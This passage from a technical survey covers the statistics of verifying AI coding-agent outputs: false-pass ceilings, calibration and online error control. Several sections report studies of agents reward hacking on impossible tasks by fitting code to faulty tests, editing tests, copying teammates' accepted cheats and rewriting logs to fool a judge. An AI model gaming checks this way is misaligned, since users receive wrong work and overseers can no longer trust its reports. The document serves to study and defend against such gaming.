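The evidence that model-written tests share errors with the code they check is indirect. In the *FeatureArc* experiment, agents' own tests barely separated working code from broken code. This could happen because an agent misread a requirement and then wrote both the code and the tests from that misreading, or because the tests were weak. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by running one model's tests on wrong programs written by that model and by other models, then comparing the pass rates.

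### Why a fair average is not enough

Chettupalli and Dingari show the same error in its simplest form with a coin example. One flip decides every result of an exam, so a betting test admits a useless skill half the time.

Before the flip, the average effect is zero, but once the first result is known, the second is certain. In a retry loop, choosing a candidate has the same effect as the flip because it fixes V before the first check. A valid ceiling has to cover every wrong candidate the agent might submit, including the 5% that always pass.

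Chettupalli and Dingari list the conditions under which a fair average is enough in their exams. The task variants must be fresh and unpredictable, as they already are in their registry, and the agent must carry no memory or cached results from one variant to the next. The examiner must randomise whether the agent works first with or without the skill, and any rule for excluding a run must not depend on whether the agent had the skill in that run.

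The examiner must also count results in the order of the variants, not the order in which they finish. In a coding loop that runs tests in parallel, passing tests may finish in seconds while failing ones run until they time out. The first results to arrive will then be mostly passes, and a loop that stops early will count only those early results.

### Learning that breaks the ceiling

An agent can learn a lot from feedback without breaking the guarantee. Suppose its first wrong drafts pass 2% of checks and its later ones pass 15%. Its mistakes have become much harder to catch, but a rule that assumes wrong drafts pass at most 20% of the time remains valid, because that limit still holds whatever happened in earlier attempts.

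The guarantee fails when learning pushes the rate above the ceiling. For example, requiring the t-th candidate to pass t + 1 independent checks keeps the total false-accept probability at 5% if f stays at 0.2. But if every candidate is wrong and f rises by 0.1 with each attempt, from 0.2 on the first to 0.9 on the eighth, the probability of a false accept reaches 16% by the fifth attempt and 61% by the eighth.

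If f levels off at 0.5, the total stays at about 15% however long the run lasts. A user who expects this can set the ceiling at 0.5 from the start. With that ceiling, the first candidate needs six straight passes instead of three under the 6α/(π²t²) schedule, and a correct candidate gains evidence about a third as fast. If f can approach 1, however, any ceiling high enough to cover it prevents the rule from accepting anything.

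### Pass rates on impossible tasks

To measure how often agents produce wrong work that passes, researchers use tasks that agents cannot pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written specification. Either one test requires a wrong value (the one-off version) or two tests contradict each other (the conflicting version). The instructions told agents to follow the specification and not to change the tests, so any candidate that passes is wrong and counts as a cheat. The pass rate is therefore the false-accept rate of a loop that accepts any candidate that passes these tests.

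On tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in large code repositories, GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed 2.9% of the one-off tasks from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming-contest problems. The SWE-bench figures may be somewhat off, because *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) found that the benchmark's own changes had broken the test file in 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones, and left those tasks out.

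Zhong and colleagues also let agents submit several times, with feedback after each failure. Averaged over models, the pass rate rose from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks and from 33% to 38% on the conflicting tasks. The extra submissions thus raised the rate of false accepts on impossible tasks more than the rate of correct results on solvable ones.

Zhong and colleagues suggest that models may be more inclined to cheat after honest attempts fail. The figures do not establish this because they are totals for whole runs, which rise with more submissions even when the rate per submission is constant or falling. With up to ten submissions, the increase from 33% to 38% is less than 1% per additional submission among the runs that had not yet passed. The agents could also run the visible tests before submitting, so a single submission may already follow many rounds of feedback.

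Newer models differ widely. Ghosh ran three of them on impossible LiveCodeBench tasks with up to three submissions:

| Model | One-off tasks passed | Conflicting tasks passed | All impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 | 0 of 90 | 2.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 | 0 of 60 | 1.7% |

Sonnet's overall rate of 21.7% is close to the running example's f, but it is the average of 43% on one-off tasks and zero on the other kind. A user who took 0.22 as an upper bound would underestimate the rate on one-off tasks by a factor of two.

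Ghosh also found that in 16 of the 55 cheats, the agent fitted its code to the faulty test in its first draft, before running any tests. The number of consecutive failures before a cheat distinguished cheating runs from the others no better than chance (AUROC 0.52, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In these runs, then, f was high from the start and did not rise with failures.

*Breaking Bad* (2026) found a build-up before cheating on the SWE-bench version. The researchers tracked a pattern in the model's internal activations that corresponds to a task going badly. In 85% of cheating runs, the pattern was stronger in the three turns before the cheat than ten to twenty turns earlier, and this rise separated cheating from non-cheating runs with an AUROC of 0.77. The two studies may have reached different results because their tasks differed. An agent working on a single function can see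 the contradiction as soon as it reads the tests, but in a large repository it may discover it only after several failures.

Evidence is also mixed on whether models cheat more on harder tasks. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), agents played games such as Wordle that they could win by exploiting a planted flaw, and most models exploited it more often as the games got harder. Zhong and colleagues found the opposite on SWE-bench, where models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. If f rises with difficulty, late accepts are even less trustworthy than calculated earlier, because the tasks still running after many attempts are mostly hard.

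### When the history contains a cheat

The clearest evidence that history changes f comes from experiments on teams of agents. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents contest problems with one faulty test and varied what each agent could see of its teammates' work. Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

| What the agent saw | Agents that cheated |
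|---|---|
| Nothing, working alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat, after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected all but one of the 172 cheats in the last row, so a verifier can judge one candidate correctly and still leave a record that makes the next candidate more likely to cheat. After one accepted cheat, the true rate was almost five times a ceiling of 0.2, which might seem generous to someone who measured 7% on agents working alone.

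An agent's own record can have a similar effect. When Vaid presented an accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents cheated, compared with all 84 when it was presented as a teammate's work. Honest failures had a smaller effect, as 14% of agents cheated when shown six failed honest solutions, compared with none when the record was empty.

The effect also carried over to a new problem with an empty record. When the same conversation continued, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted on the first problem cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting a new conversation may lower f again, although Vaid did not test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the record would do the same.

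In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on a second problem in the same networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Models differed just as much. When Claude Opus 5.5 could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These differences make it risky to apply a cheating rate from one task or model to another.

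Training can also change f between runs. In *CoHARL*, Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained a coding model while a second model rewrote the code around it, with rewards that depended partly on test results. A rewrite could have exposed the hidden tests, so they added an automatic audit. In a separate probe, the audit rejected six such rewrites, and an inspection of five accepted rewrites found no access to the tests. The audit protects the tests, but training that rewards passes may still produce a model whose wrong work passes more often.

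### Instructions and protected checkers

Instructions can reduce cheating, but not reliably. In Ghosh's study, adding one sentence to Sonnet's instructions reduced its cheats on 60 tasks from 22 to between one and eight, depending on the sentence. The strictest of four prompts tested by Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks from 92% to 1%, but left o3, another OpenAI model, at 33%. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and judges classified 57% of final solutions as exploiting them. A prompt about valid methods lowered that rate by only six percentage points. Such a sentence is easy to add, but users cannot treat the lower rate as an upper bound.

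Stopping the agent from editing the checker prevents one kind of false pass. Bhardwaj and colleagues require this in their design for agent loops. They describe the checker's independence as structural rather than statistical, because the agent cannot alter the verdict but its errors may still coincide with the checker's, especially if models wrote both the work and the checker. A protected checker can also fail if it relies on a value the agent supplies, such as a component's own report of whether it meets a requirement.

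How much protecting the tests helps depends on how the agent cheats. Zhong and colleagues found that read-only tests were particularly effective against Claude Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing tests. In Ghosh's study, all 55 cheats relied on the submitted code and left the test file unchanged at the end, so write protection alone would have prevented none of them. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, hiding the tests reduced passes on impossible tasks to near zero but also lowered performance on the original tasks.

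A judge that reads the agent's own log needs similar protection. In a scripted demonstration, Ghosh showed that a judge can miss a violation if the agent has rewritten the log. Sonnet never altered its log in 40 live runs, so the true rate of tampering is below about 9% with 95% confidence. Giving the judge a copy of the log that the agent can't access removes this risk.

### Combining different verifiers

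A second verifier helps to the extent that it catches wrong candidates that the first one misses. Suppose two verifiers each have a blind spot covering 5% of wrong candidates, and the loop accepts a candidate only if both pass it. If the blind spots are independent, 0.25% of wrong candidates fall into both. If their correlation is 0.39, the figure Kohli measured for errors in general, the overlap is 2.1%.

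These overlaps determine how many wrong candidates a run can contain before the false-accept probability exceeds 0.05, even with unlimited checks of each candidate. The limit is 20 wrong candidates if the verifiers' blind spots are independent, but only two if they are correlated. Adding the second verifier is worthwhile in both cases, but neither pair of verifiers supports unlimited retries.

The checks in Ghosh's results partly overlapped. Fixed rules applied to a protected record caught 27 of the 55 cheats, all of which the judge had also caught. But in the 40 live runs, the judge caught a cheat that the rules missed, and a network counter recorded a connection attempt that the judge missed.

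Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend requiring a pass from both a deterministic check and a model judge. Their Theorem 10.3 states that adding the judge to the deterministic check cannot increase false accepts and can only increase false rejects. False accepts cannot increase because every candidate that passes both has passed the deterministic check. This requires no assumption about the judge, so it holds even if an agent persuades the judge to pass everything.

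However, the theorem applies to one candidate at a time. In a retry loop, rejecting correct work leads to more attempts, which may be wrong. The judge described earlier accepted 25% of correct answers and 32% of wrong ones on Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose the loop adds such a judge to a deterministic check with s = 0.9 and f = 0.2, and the two make independent errors. The probability of accepting a given wrong candidate falls from 20% to 6.4%. But if 30% of attempts are correct and the loop retries until something passes, the share of accepted outputs that are wrong rises from 34% to 40%.

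The user can multiply the two false-pass rates to get a ceiling of 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the pair only if the judge passes at most 20% of the wrong candidates that have already passed the deterministic check. Errors in those candidates are harder to detect, so the judge may well pass a larger share of them than of wrong candidates in general. Without evidence about how often the judge passes them, the only safe ceiling for the pair is the deterministic check's own, 0.2.

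### Abstaining

An agent can be allowed to abstain when a task has no honest solution. Zhong and colleagues let agents stop and ask for human help, which reduced GPT-5's cheating rate on conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. This option reduced performance on the original tasks only slightly, but it helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. It also works only if the agent notices the problem and chooses to report it.

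If at most a share g of wrong candidates can pass all the checks, whatever the history, a loop that abstains after α/g candidates keeps its false-accept probability within α without relying on the agent's cooperation. With α = 0.05, a g of 0.25% allows 20 candidates, and a g of 5% allows one. For the single judge with the 5% blind spot, g stays slightly above 5% after any finite number of checks, so the loop cannot accept even one candidate within the guarantee. Running more checks on unlabelled work does not reveal the blind spot, because a wrong candidate that always passes produces the same results as a correct one.

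## Measuring the false-pass ceiling

Labelled work can reveal a verifier's blind spots, which unlabelled work hides. When a candidate is known to be wrong, any pass is an error, so the share of known-wrong candidates that pass is an estimate of f. An estimate is not enough for the acceptance rules, which need a ceiling, g, that f will not exceed on the wrong candidates the agent has yet to produce.

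### Counting passes among known wrong candidates

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Collect candidates from the same agent and the same kind of task that the loop will handle.
2. Label them by a stronger standard than the verifier, such as a much larger test suite or an expert review, and keep the wrong ones.
3. Run the verifier on each of these n wrong candidates and count the passes.
4. Compute an upper confidence bound on f. At 95% confidence, this is the rate at which so few passes would have only a 5% chance of occurring.

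The calculation is simplest when no wrong candidate passes. If the true false-pass rate is f, the probability of zero passes in n independent trials is (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for f gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>. Carter and Woolson (2004) derive this bound in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* for small drug trials in which no patient has a side effect. For large n it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With zero passes, a ceiling of 20% requires 14 wrong candidates, 5% requires 59, and 1% requires 299.

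The same count on correct candidates estimates s. This estimate can be rougher, since an error in s reduces power but never raises the false-accept rate.

### Paying for the chance that the ceiling is wrong

Because the sample is random, a 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low. Let δ be that chance, and let α be the rule's guaranteed limit on the probability of a false accept when the ceiling holds. A false accept requires either that the ceiling is too low or that the loop accepts a wrong result even though the ceiling holds, so its overall probability is at most δ + α.

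A 95% bound would use up a total budget of 0.05 before the first check. A user could instead set δ at 0.01 and leave 0.04 for the loop. The bound then needs 99% confidence, so zero passes support a ceiling of about 4.6/n instead of 3/n.

The table shows the effect of this in the running example when exactly 20% of wrong candidates pass. The loop requires consecutive passes under the 6α/(π²t²) schedule.

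| Wrong candidates tested | Passes | 99% ceiling on f | Passes needed, candidate 1 | Passes needed, candidate 10 | Correct 10th candidate gets through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 48% | 6 | 12 | 28% |
| 100 | 20 | 31% | 4 | 8 | 43% |
| 200 | 40 | 27% | 3 | 7 | 48% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 23% | 3 | 6 | 53% |
| f known exactly | – | 20% | 3 | 6 | 53% |

A few hundred labelled failures are enough to recover most of the statistical power, but with only twenty, the loop has to treat a fairly good verifier as little better than chance.

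The δ part of the budget differs from the α part because all runs that use one calibration share its ceiling. Each run has its own chance of a false accept, but if the ceiling is too low, it is too low for all of them.

The table also relies on multiplying false-pass rates, which assumes that passes are independent. For the tenth candidate, multiplying across six passes gives a rate far lower than any of these samples could show directly. To show by counting alone that wrong candidates get through at most 0.024% of the time, the tenth candidate's level, a user would need to test about 19,000 wrong candidates without a single accept.

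A user can at least test the assumption by running the verifier several times on each wrong candidate. Suppose 5% of wrong candidates have a flaw that the verifier always misses. A sample of 100 wrong candidates will contain about five that pass all ten of ten checks. If every wrong candidate had a 20% chance of passing each independent check, the chance of seeing even one in the sample would be about one in 100,000. Smaller blind spots take larger samples to find, at the same 3/n rate.

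### When the labels are wrong

The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers not to trust a count of zero side effects until they have asked how thoroughly the trial's researchers looked for them. For a verifier, the equivalent question is how reliably the stronger standard identifies wrong work.

Suppose half the candidates are correct, and a human reviewer marks 5% of the correct ones as wrong and 10% of the wrong ones as correct. In the running example, the verifier passes 23.7% of the candidates marked wrong. This overestimates the false-pass rate because some of those candidates are actually correct. The overestimate is safe but wasteful.

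*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a correction for users who know the reviewer's error rates. With p as the share of correct candidates, two equations describe the candidates that pass:

- share that pass and are "correct" to the reviewer = 0.95 × sp + 0.10 × f(1 − p)
- share that pass and are "wrong" to the reviewer = 0.05 × sp + 0.90 × f(1 − p)

In this example, the left-hand sides are 0.4375 and 0.1125. Solving the equations gives sp = 0.45 and f(1 − p) = 0.10. With p = 0.5, this recovers s = 0.9 and f = 0.2.

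The correction assumes that the reviewer and the verifier make independent errors on candidates of the same kind. If they share a blind spot, the measured false-pass rate f can be dangerously low. For example, the judge that always misses a flaw in 5% of wrong candidates and passes the rest 15.8% of the time has a true f of 20%. If the reviewer misses the same flaw, it labels those candidates correct. The measured f is then 15.8%, and repeated checks on the remaining wrong candidates do not reveal the blind spot.

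Even perfect labels leave a large margin of error when there are few of them. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate a judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set and then use the judge on a much larger one to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit. Their test widens its safety margin to allow for uncertainty in the judge's rates. Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge has the running example's s and f, and it reviews 10,000 outputs after calibration on 25 wrong and 75 correct ones. By their formula, the model passes only if its estimated failure rate is below about 17%, whereas 24% would be low enough if the judge's rates were known exactly. The 100 labels account for 98% of the variance, so more verdicts from the judge would hardly help.

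### Zero passes, then 14 of 60

The bounds so far account for random sampling error but not for a sample drawn from the wrong population. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how much that can matter.

The researchers deliberately damaged finished work products, such as contracts, data files and small programs. They labelled each edit as destructive or harmless based on the change itself, before running any check. Hand-written checks then passed none of the 209 destructive edits and all 62 harmless ones, so they were not simply rejecting everything. The researchers used the Wilson interval, a standard approximation whose upper limit after zero passes in n trials is 3.84/(n + 3.84), so the false-pass rate f appeared to be at most 1.8%.

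However, the same kinds of edit had earlier exposed defects in the checks, which the researchers then repaired. They added regression tests for 47 such defects. Zero passes after the repairs showed that these edits no longer exposed any faults in the checks, but this is weak evidence about other kinds of wrong work.

The researchers froze the checks and wrote a new family of edits, which produced the emptied work products described earlier. Most of the old edits had destroyed a whole file, including its structure. The checks initially appeared to wrongly pass 21 of the 67 new edits, but a review found that seven of these were mislabeled. One task, for example, required tests without fixed waiting times, and emptying the tests had removed the waits, so the check correctly passed the result. Excluding those seven left 14 false passes in 60, or 23.3%, with a 95% interval from 14% to 35%.

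Three of the 14 came from checks on legal documents that looked for required headings but not for any text beneath them. The researchers had already fixed that fault in a check on another kind of document, but had not applied the fix to these three.

Chance cannot explain the jump from 0% to 23%. If the first set of edits had really had a 23% pass rate, the probability of zero passes in 209 would have been far below one in a billion. The two sets contained different kinds of wrong work, and each bound applied only to its own kind. This has several consequences for a calibration set:

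- After using a set to repair a verifier, a user needs a new set to measure it.
- If the set contains several kinds of wrong work, the ceiling should come from the kind that passes most often, because an agent's future mistakes may be mostly of that kind.
- Near-copies should not count as separate trials. Three operations, which emptied a file, filled it with blanks or replaced it with filler, produced 171 of the 209 edits across 57 tasks. A check that rejects one of these will usually reject the others. If the 171 edits carry only as much information as 57 independent ones, their bound is 6.3% instead of 2.2%.
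- Label reviews should include rejected candidates. Removing mislabelled items only from those that passed can lower the estimate but never raise it.

A working agent's f depends on how often it submits hollow documents, which nobody knows, so neither 1.8% nor 23.3% can be taken as its value. The agent's own failures are a better source for estimating f, provided they include late attempts as well as first drafts. Bhardwaj and colleagues propose measuring whether the false-pass rate rises with the attempt number, but they did not have enough data to do so.

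### Adding data as it arrives

Recomputing the ceiling each time a user adds labelled failures is another form of peeking, so an ordinary 95% bound has more than a 5% chance of being too low at some point.

An anytime-valid bound avoids this by holding at every sample size. It is wider because it has to allow for the most misleading moment in the whole sequence instead of a single moment fixed in advance. On one set of results, Bhardwaj and colleagues obtained an upper bound of 6.6% with a fixed-sample method and 19.2% with an anytime-valid one. The higher ceiling might add one or two required passes per candidate, so it is better to decide on the sample size beforehand when possible.

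The extra width disappears as long as no wrong candidate has passed. To bet against the hypothesis that f is at least g, the user keeps a score that starts at 1, multiplies it by 1/(1 − g) each time the verifier rejects a wrong candidate, and drops it to zero after a pass. If the hypothesis is true, the expected multiplier is at most 1, so Ville's inequality applies. The score reaches 20 once (1 − g)<sup>n</sup> falls to 0.05, which is the same condition that gives the 3/n rule. That rule is therefore valid at every sample size until the first pass. After a pass, the last bound still holds, but this bet can't tighten it further.

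The anytime-valid intervals in this study cover the average false-pass rate over the attempts already recorded, but a retry loop needs a limit on the rate for future attempts. In simulations, a nominal 95% interval contained the wider population's rate only 83% of the time when all attempts came from one step of a workflow, and 99.8% of the time when they came from 30 steps. Failures from many different tasks are therefore more useful for setting this limit than the same number from one task.

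### Reading f and s from a rejection table

Published studies often report rejections in a form that does not give f directly. In the retail customer-service experiment, Zhang and colleagues report that the verifier rejected 83 of 137 wrong runs and 16 of 92 correct ones. The second figure gives an s of about 83%. The value of f is 36.6%, as calculated earlier, which leaves out six wrong runs that the verifier never checked. Counting those six as passes would give 54/137, or 39%.

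The correction matters more for a second set-up in the same study, in which the agent also had a plan, memory and a repair step:

| Set-up | Wrong runs | Never claimed to finish | Rejected | Passed | f | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier only | 137 | 6 | 83 | 48 | 37% | 83% |
| Full set of aids | 91 | 27 | 38 | 26 | 41% | 90% |

The verifier rejected 42% of all wrong runs in the second set-up, compared with 61% in the first. Most of the difference comes from the 27 runs that it never checked.

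With s = 0.83 and f = 0.37, a pass multiplies the odds that the work is correct by 2.3, compared with 4.5 in the running example. From 131 checks, the 99% ceiling on f is 47%. At that ceiling, the likelihood ratio reaches 20 after six straight passes, rather than the running example's two.

Six passes from this verifier would be weak evidence. It used the same model as the agent and read at most the last eight messages of the dialogue, each cut to 300 characters. It could not look at the database, so it could not confirm that a refund or cancellation had gone through, and asking it again would not give it any new information.

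The rates also changed with the task. In a small pilot on airline bookings, the verifier again rejected 61% of wrong runs, but it also rejected seven of 17 correct ones, so s fell to 59%. Relying on the retail figures would still have given roughly the right ceiling, but the loop would have rejected far more correct runs than expected.

### Calibrating on the scores of a whole run

Some verifiers score every action an agent takes, so there is no single pass rate to measure. *E-valuator*, which its developers revised in May 2026, calibrates on complete labelled runs instead:

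1. Split the labelled runs into two halves.
2. With the first half, train a simple classifier for each step that predicts from the scores so far whether the run will succeed. If c is the predicted probability of success and π is the share of successful runs, the *density ratio* is ((1 − c)/c) × (π/(1 − π)). It estimates how many times more likely those scores are in a failing run than in a successful one.
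3. With the second half, record the highest ratio that each successful run reaches, and set the threshold so that few successful runs exceed it.

If the ratios were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold of 1/α and the third step would be unnecessary. That guarantee does not hold for estimated ratios, so the threshold is calibrated instead. With probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration sample, the method then wrongly flags at most a share α of successful runs. The overall false-alarm rate is therefore at most α + δ, as with a measured ceiling.

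The zero-pass formula also gives the smallest usable sample, since (1 − α)<sup>n</sup> must be at most δ. In the experiments, α gets 90% of the error allowance and δ gets 10%. With a total allowance of 5%, the second half alone must contain at least 116 successful runs. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the method never flags anything.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches, the results at an allowed false-alarm rate of 40% were as follows:

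| Method | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 84% | 60% |
| Density ratio with a version of Ville's threshold | 84% | 41% |
| Density ratio with a calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
| Raw score with a calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |

Calibration kept the error within its limit, and the density ratio provided most of the statistical power. The practical benefit was modest. On the MATH benchmark, stopping flagged runs early saved 16% of tokens but lowered accuracy from 57% to 49%, a relative drop of about 14%.

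In this form the guarantee does not limit false accepts, but according to a footnote in *E-valuator*, users can swap the two hypotheses. The ratio then measures evidence of success, the threshold comes from the failing calibration runs, and the method accepts at most a fraction α + δ of failing runs.

Dividing the budget across a retry loop's candidates requires very small values of α, and the sample size grows in proportion to 1/α. For the tenth candidate, with α at 0.03% and δ at 0.5%, setting the threshold would require more than 17,000 failing runs. The guarantee also assumes that new runs are independent draws from the same source as the calibration runs. Successive attempts in a retry loop are not independent, so the user would have to calibrate on complete retry runs, as Hegazy and colleagues do.

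Calibration can fail badly when the source changes. Wu and colleagues tested VRR-Stop, a stopping rule for repair loops, using error rates measured under different conditions. In one test with a changed model, the calibrated rule ended with 22% of answers correct, compared with 80% if no repairs had been made. A more cautious version that falls back on the original answer kept 79% correct. In another test with a changed model, the calibrated rule did no harm, so a user cannot assume that old rates will transfer or that they won't.

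### What happens if the ceiling is too low

Suppose the user assumes a ceiling g, but wrong candidates really pass at a higher rate f. Checks are still independent, and every candidate is wrong. Under the 6α/(π²t²) schedule, candidate t needs k straight passes, where k is the smallest number with g<sup>k</sup> ≤ α<sub>t</sub>. The effect of the mistake follows in three steps:

1. Write f as g<sup>r</sup>, where r = log(1/f)/log(1/g). If f is above g, r is below 1.
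2. The chance of accepting candidate t is f<sup>k</sup> = (g<sup>k</sup>)<sup>r</sup>, which is at most α<sub>t</sub><sup>r</sup>.
3. Since α<sub>t</sub> falls as 1/t², these chances fall as 1/t<sup>2r</sup>. Their sum is finite only if 2r is greater than 1, which means that f is below the square root of g.

For g = 0.2, the square root is about 0.45. Below that rate, a false accept is not certain even in an endless run, but its probability can still exceed the budget. These are calculated values for g = 0.2 and a budget of 0.05:

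| True false-pass rate | False accept within 100 wrong candidates | False accept ever |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 25% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| 30% | 7.9% | 8.7% |
| 35% | 15% | 20% |
| 40% | 28% | 48% |
| 50% | 66% | 100% |

When the ceiling is right, the risk is well below 5% because the loop has to round up to a whole number of passes. This margin keeps the risk within 5% even if the true false-pass rate is 25%, so setting the ceiling slightly too low has little effect. Above 25%, the risk climbs steeply.

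A schedule whose levels fall faster tolerates larger mistakes. If the levels fall as 1/t³, the limit is the cube root of g, or 58%, but the hundredth candidate needs 11 straight passes instead of 8.

The likelihood-ratio test is less tolerant than a rule that demands straight passes, because a wrong candidate can fail a check and still recover. With the running example's multipliers of 4.5 and 0.125, the score raised to the power r is a valid test score for a wrong candidate as long as

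f × 4.5<sup>r</sup> + (1 − f) × 0.125<sup>r</sup> ≤ 1.

Ville's inequality then limits the chance of accepting candidate t to α<sub>t</sub><sup>r</sup>. The sum is again finite only if r can be greater than one half, which requires f to be below about 37%. The retail verifier's measured rate is almost exactly at this limit, so a loop designed for an assumed rate of 20% would have no margin with this verifier.

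The hand-written checks would have far exceeded either limit. A user who trusted the 1.8% bound would accept the first candidate after one pass and each of the next eight after two. If hollow documents pass at 23.3%, the first wrong candidate has a 23% chance of a false accept. Even if repeated checks were independent, the chance of at least one false accept would reach 52% by the tenth wrong candidate. A false accept would eventually be certain, because 23.3% is above the square root of 1.8%, about 13%.

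## Error rates among accepted outputs over many tasks

A valid ceiling and a spending schedule limit the chance of a false accept in one run. Someone who runs thousands of tasks often cares more about the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. That share can be large even when every run stays within its error budget.

Suppose a company gives an agent 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are feasible. The acceptance rule accepts an output on 5% of the infeasible tasks and 80% of the feasible ones, and every output it accepts on a feasible task is correct. The company receives about 48 wrong outputs and 40 correct ones, so about 54% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

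### Cho and Sun's bound

Proposition 1 in Cho and Sun's paper, the bound on the wrong share given earlier, covers this situation. Their release wrapper limits the probability of release on an infeasible task to α. As before, π is the share of infeasible tasks, p the probability of release on a feasible task, and q the share of wrong outputs among releases on feasible tasks. The bound follows in three steps:

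1. Per task, infeasible tasks contribute at most πα releases on average, and feasible tasks contribute (1 − π)p. The share w of releases that come from infeasible tasks is therefore at most πα / (πα + (1 − π)p).
2. At worst, every release on an infeasible task is wrong. On feasible tasks, a share q is wrong.
3. The overall wrong share is at most w + (1 − w)q, which equals q + (1 − q)w.

The table uses α = 0.05 and p = 0.8.

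| Feasible tasks | Bound on wrong share, q = 0 | Bound on wrong share, q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7% | 11% |
| 50% | 5.9% | 15% |
| 10% | 36% | 42% |
| 5% | 54% | 59% |
| 1% | 86% | 87% |

A smaller α reduces only w. With 5% of tasks feasible and q = 0, the user would need an α of about 0.2% to reduce the wrong share to 5%. The evidence threshold would then rise from 20 to about 450, and p would probably fall as well. No choice of α can bring the bound below q. The guarantee does not limit q, which is 34% in the running example when 30% of attempts are correct.

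Alpha-spending across candidates limits false accepts on feasible tasks too, so its bound does not depend on q. If each run has at most an α chance of a false accept, and a share A of runs end in an accept, then the share of accepted outputs that are wrong is at most α/A. A user can measure A without labelling any outputs. With α = 5%, the bound is 10% if half of all runs end in an accept, but it rises to an uninformative 100% if only 5% do.

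### The false discovery rate

Statisticians who test many hypotheses usually control the *false discovery rate*, or FDR. A discovery is a rejected null hypothesis, which here means an accepted output. Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, define the FDR as the expected value of the false discovery proportion, which is the number of false discoveries divided by the number of all discoveries, or zero if there are no discoveries. An online procedure controls the FDR at 5% if the FDR stays at or below 5% after every test in a stream of unknown length.

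If every candidate in a stream is wrong, accepting even one makes the proportion of wrong outputs among those accepted 100%. The false discovery rate (FDR), which is the expected value of that proportion, then equals the probability of accepting anything, so a rule that controls the FDR at 5% must accept nothing in at least 95% of such streams. If a stream has many correct candidates, the same rule may accept 50 wrong outputs among 1,000 accepted. In the example with 50 feasible tasks, a valid rule would have to be much stricter than 5% per task.

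The FDR is an average over possible streams, so the share of accepted outputs that are wrong can be higher in any one stream. It also pools all tasks. If an agent accepts 950 correct outputs on easy tasks and 50 wrong outputs on hard ones, 5% of its accepted outputs are wrong, even though every output it accepted on a hard task is wrong.

### How earlier results set the next level

An online procedure chooses each test's level before the test begins, using the results so far. Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the first such procedure, *alpha-investing*, in 2008. It treats the error budget as money:

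1. For a 5% target, the user starts with wealth of 0.0475.
2. Before each test, the user picks a level a that the current wealth can cover.
3. If the test doesn't reject, the wealth falls by a/(1 − a).
4. If the test rejects, the wealth rises by 0.05.

Four tests at the 1% level without a discovery reduce the wealth to 0.007, so the fifth test must use a level of about 0.7% or less. A discovery on that test raises the wealth to 0.057. Alpha-investing allows dependence between tests as long as the probability of rejecting each true null, given the earlier results, is at most the test's level. It limits a variant of the FDR, the expected number of false discoveries divided by roughly one plus the expected number of discoveries.

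*LORD*, by Adel Javanmard and Andrea Montanari, sets each test's significance level according to how recent the earlier discoveries are. Each discovery adds a new spending schedule to the initial one, and the level for the next test is the sum of the amounts from all the schedules. Suppose the schedules fall as 1/t² and the user reserves half of a 5% budget for the initial schedule. The level of the 100th test is 0.00015% if there have been no discoveries, and 1.5% if the first discovery came at the 99th test. The standard proof that LORD controls FDR requires independent p-values.

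*LOND*, also by Javanmard and Montanari, counts discoveries without regard to when they happened. The level of test t is

α<sub>t</sub> = αγ<sub>t</sub>(R<sub>t−1</sub> + 1),

where R<sub>t−1</sub> is the number of discoveries before test t and the fixed shares γ<sub>t</sub> add up to at most 1. With the 1/t² schedule, a first discovery on the 99th test only doubles the next level, from 0.0003% to 0.0006%.

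Xu and Ramdas's *e-LOND* uses the same levels but rejects when an e-value reaches 1/α<sub>t</sub>. This change affects which kinds of dependence the procedure allows:

| Procedure | What raises the next level | What lowers it | Dependence allowed for FDR control |
|---|---|---|---|
| LORD | Recent discoveries | Tests since the last discovery | Independent p-values |
| LORD* | Recent discoveries | Tests since the last discovery | Dependence the user can specify in advance |
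| LOND | Total discoveries | Position in the stream | Independent or positively dependent p-values |
| r-LOND | Total discoveries | Position, plus a further reduction | Any |
| e-LOND | Total discoveries | Position in the stream | Any |

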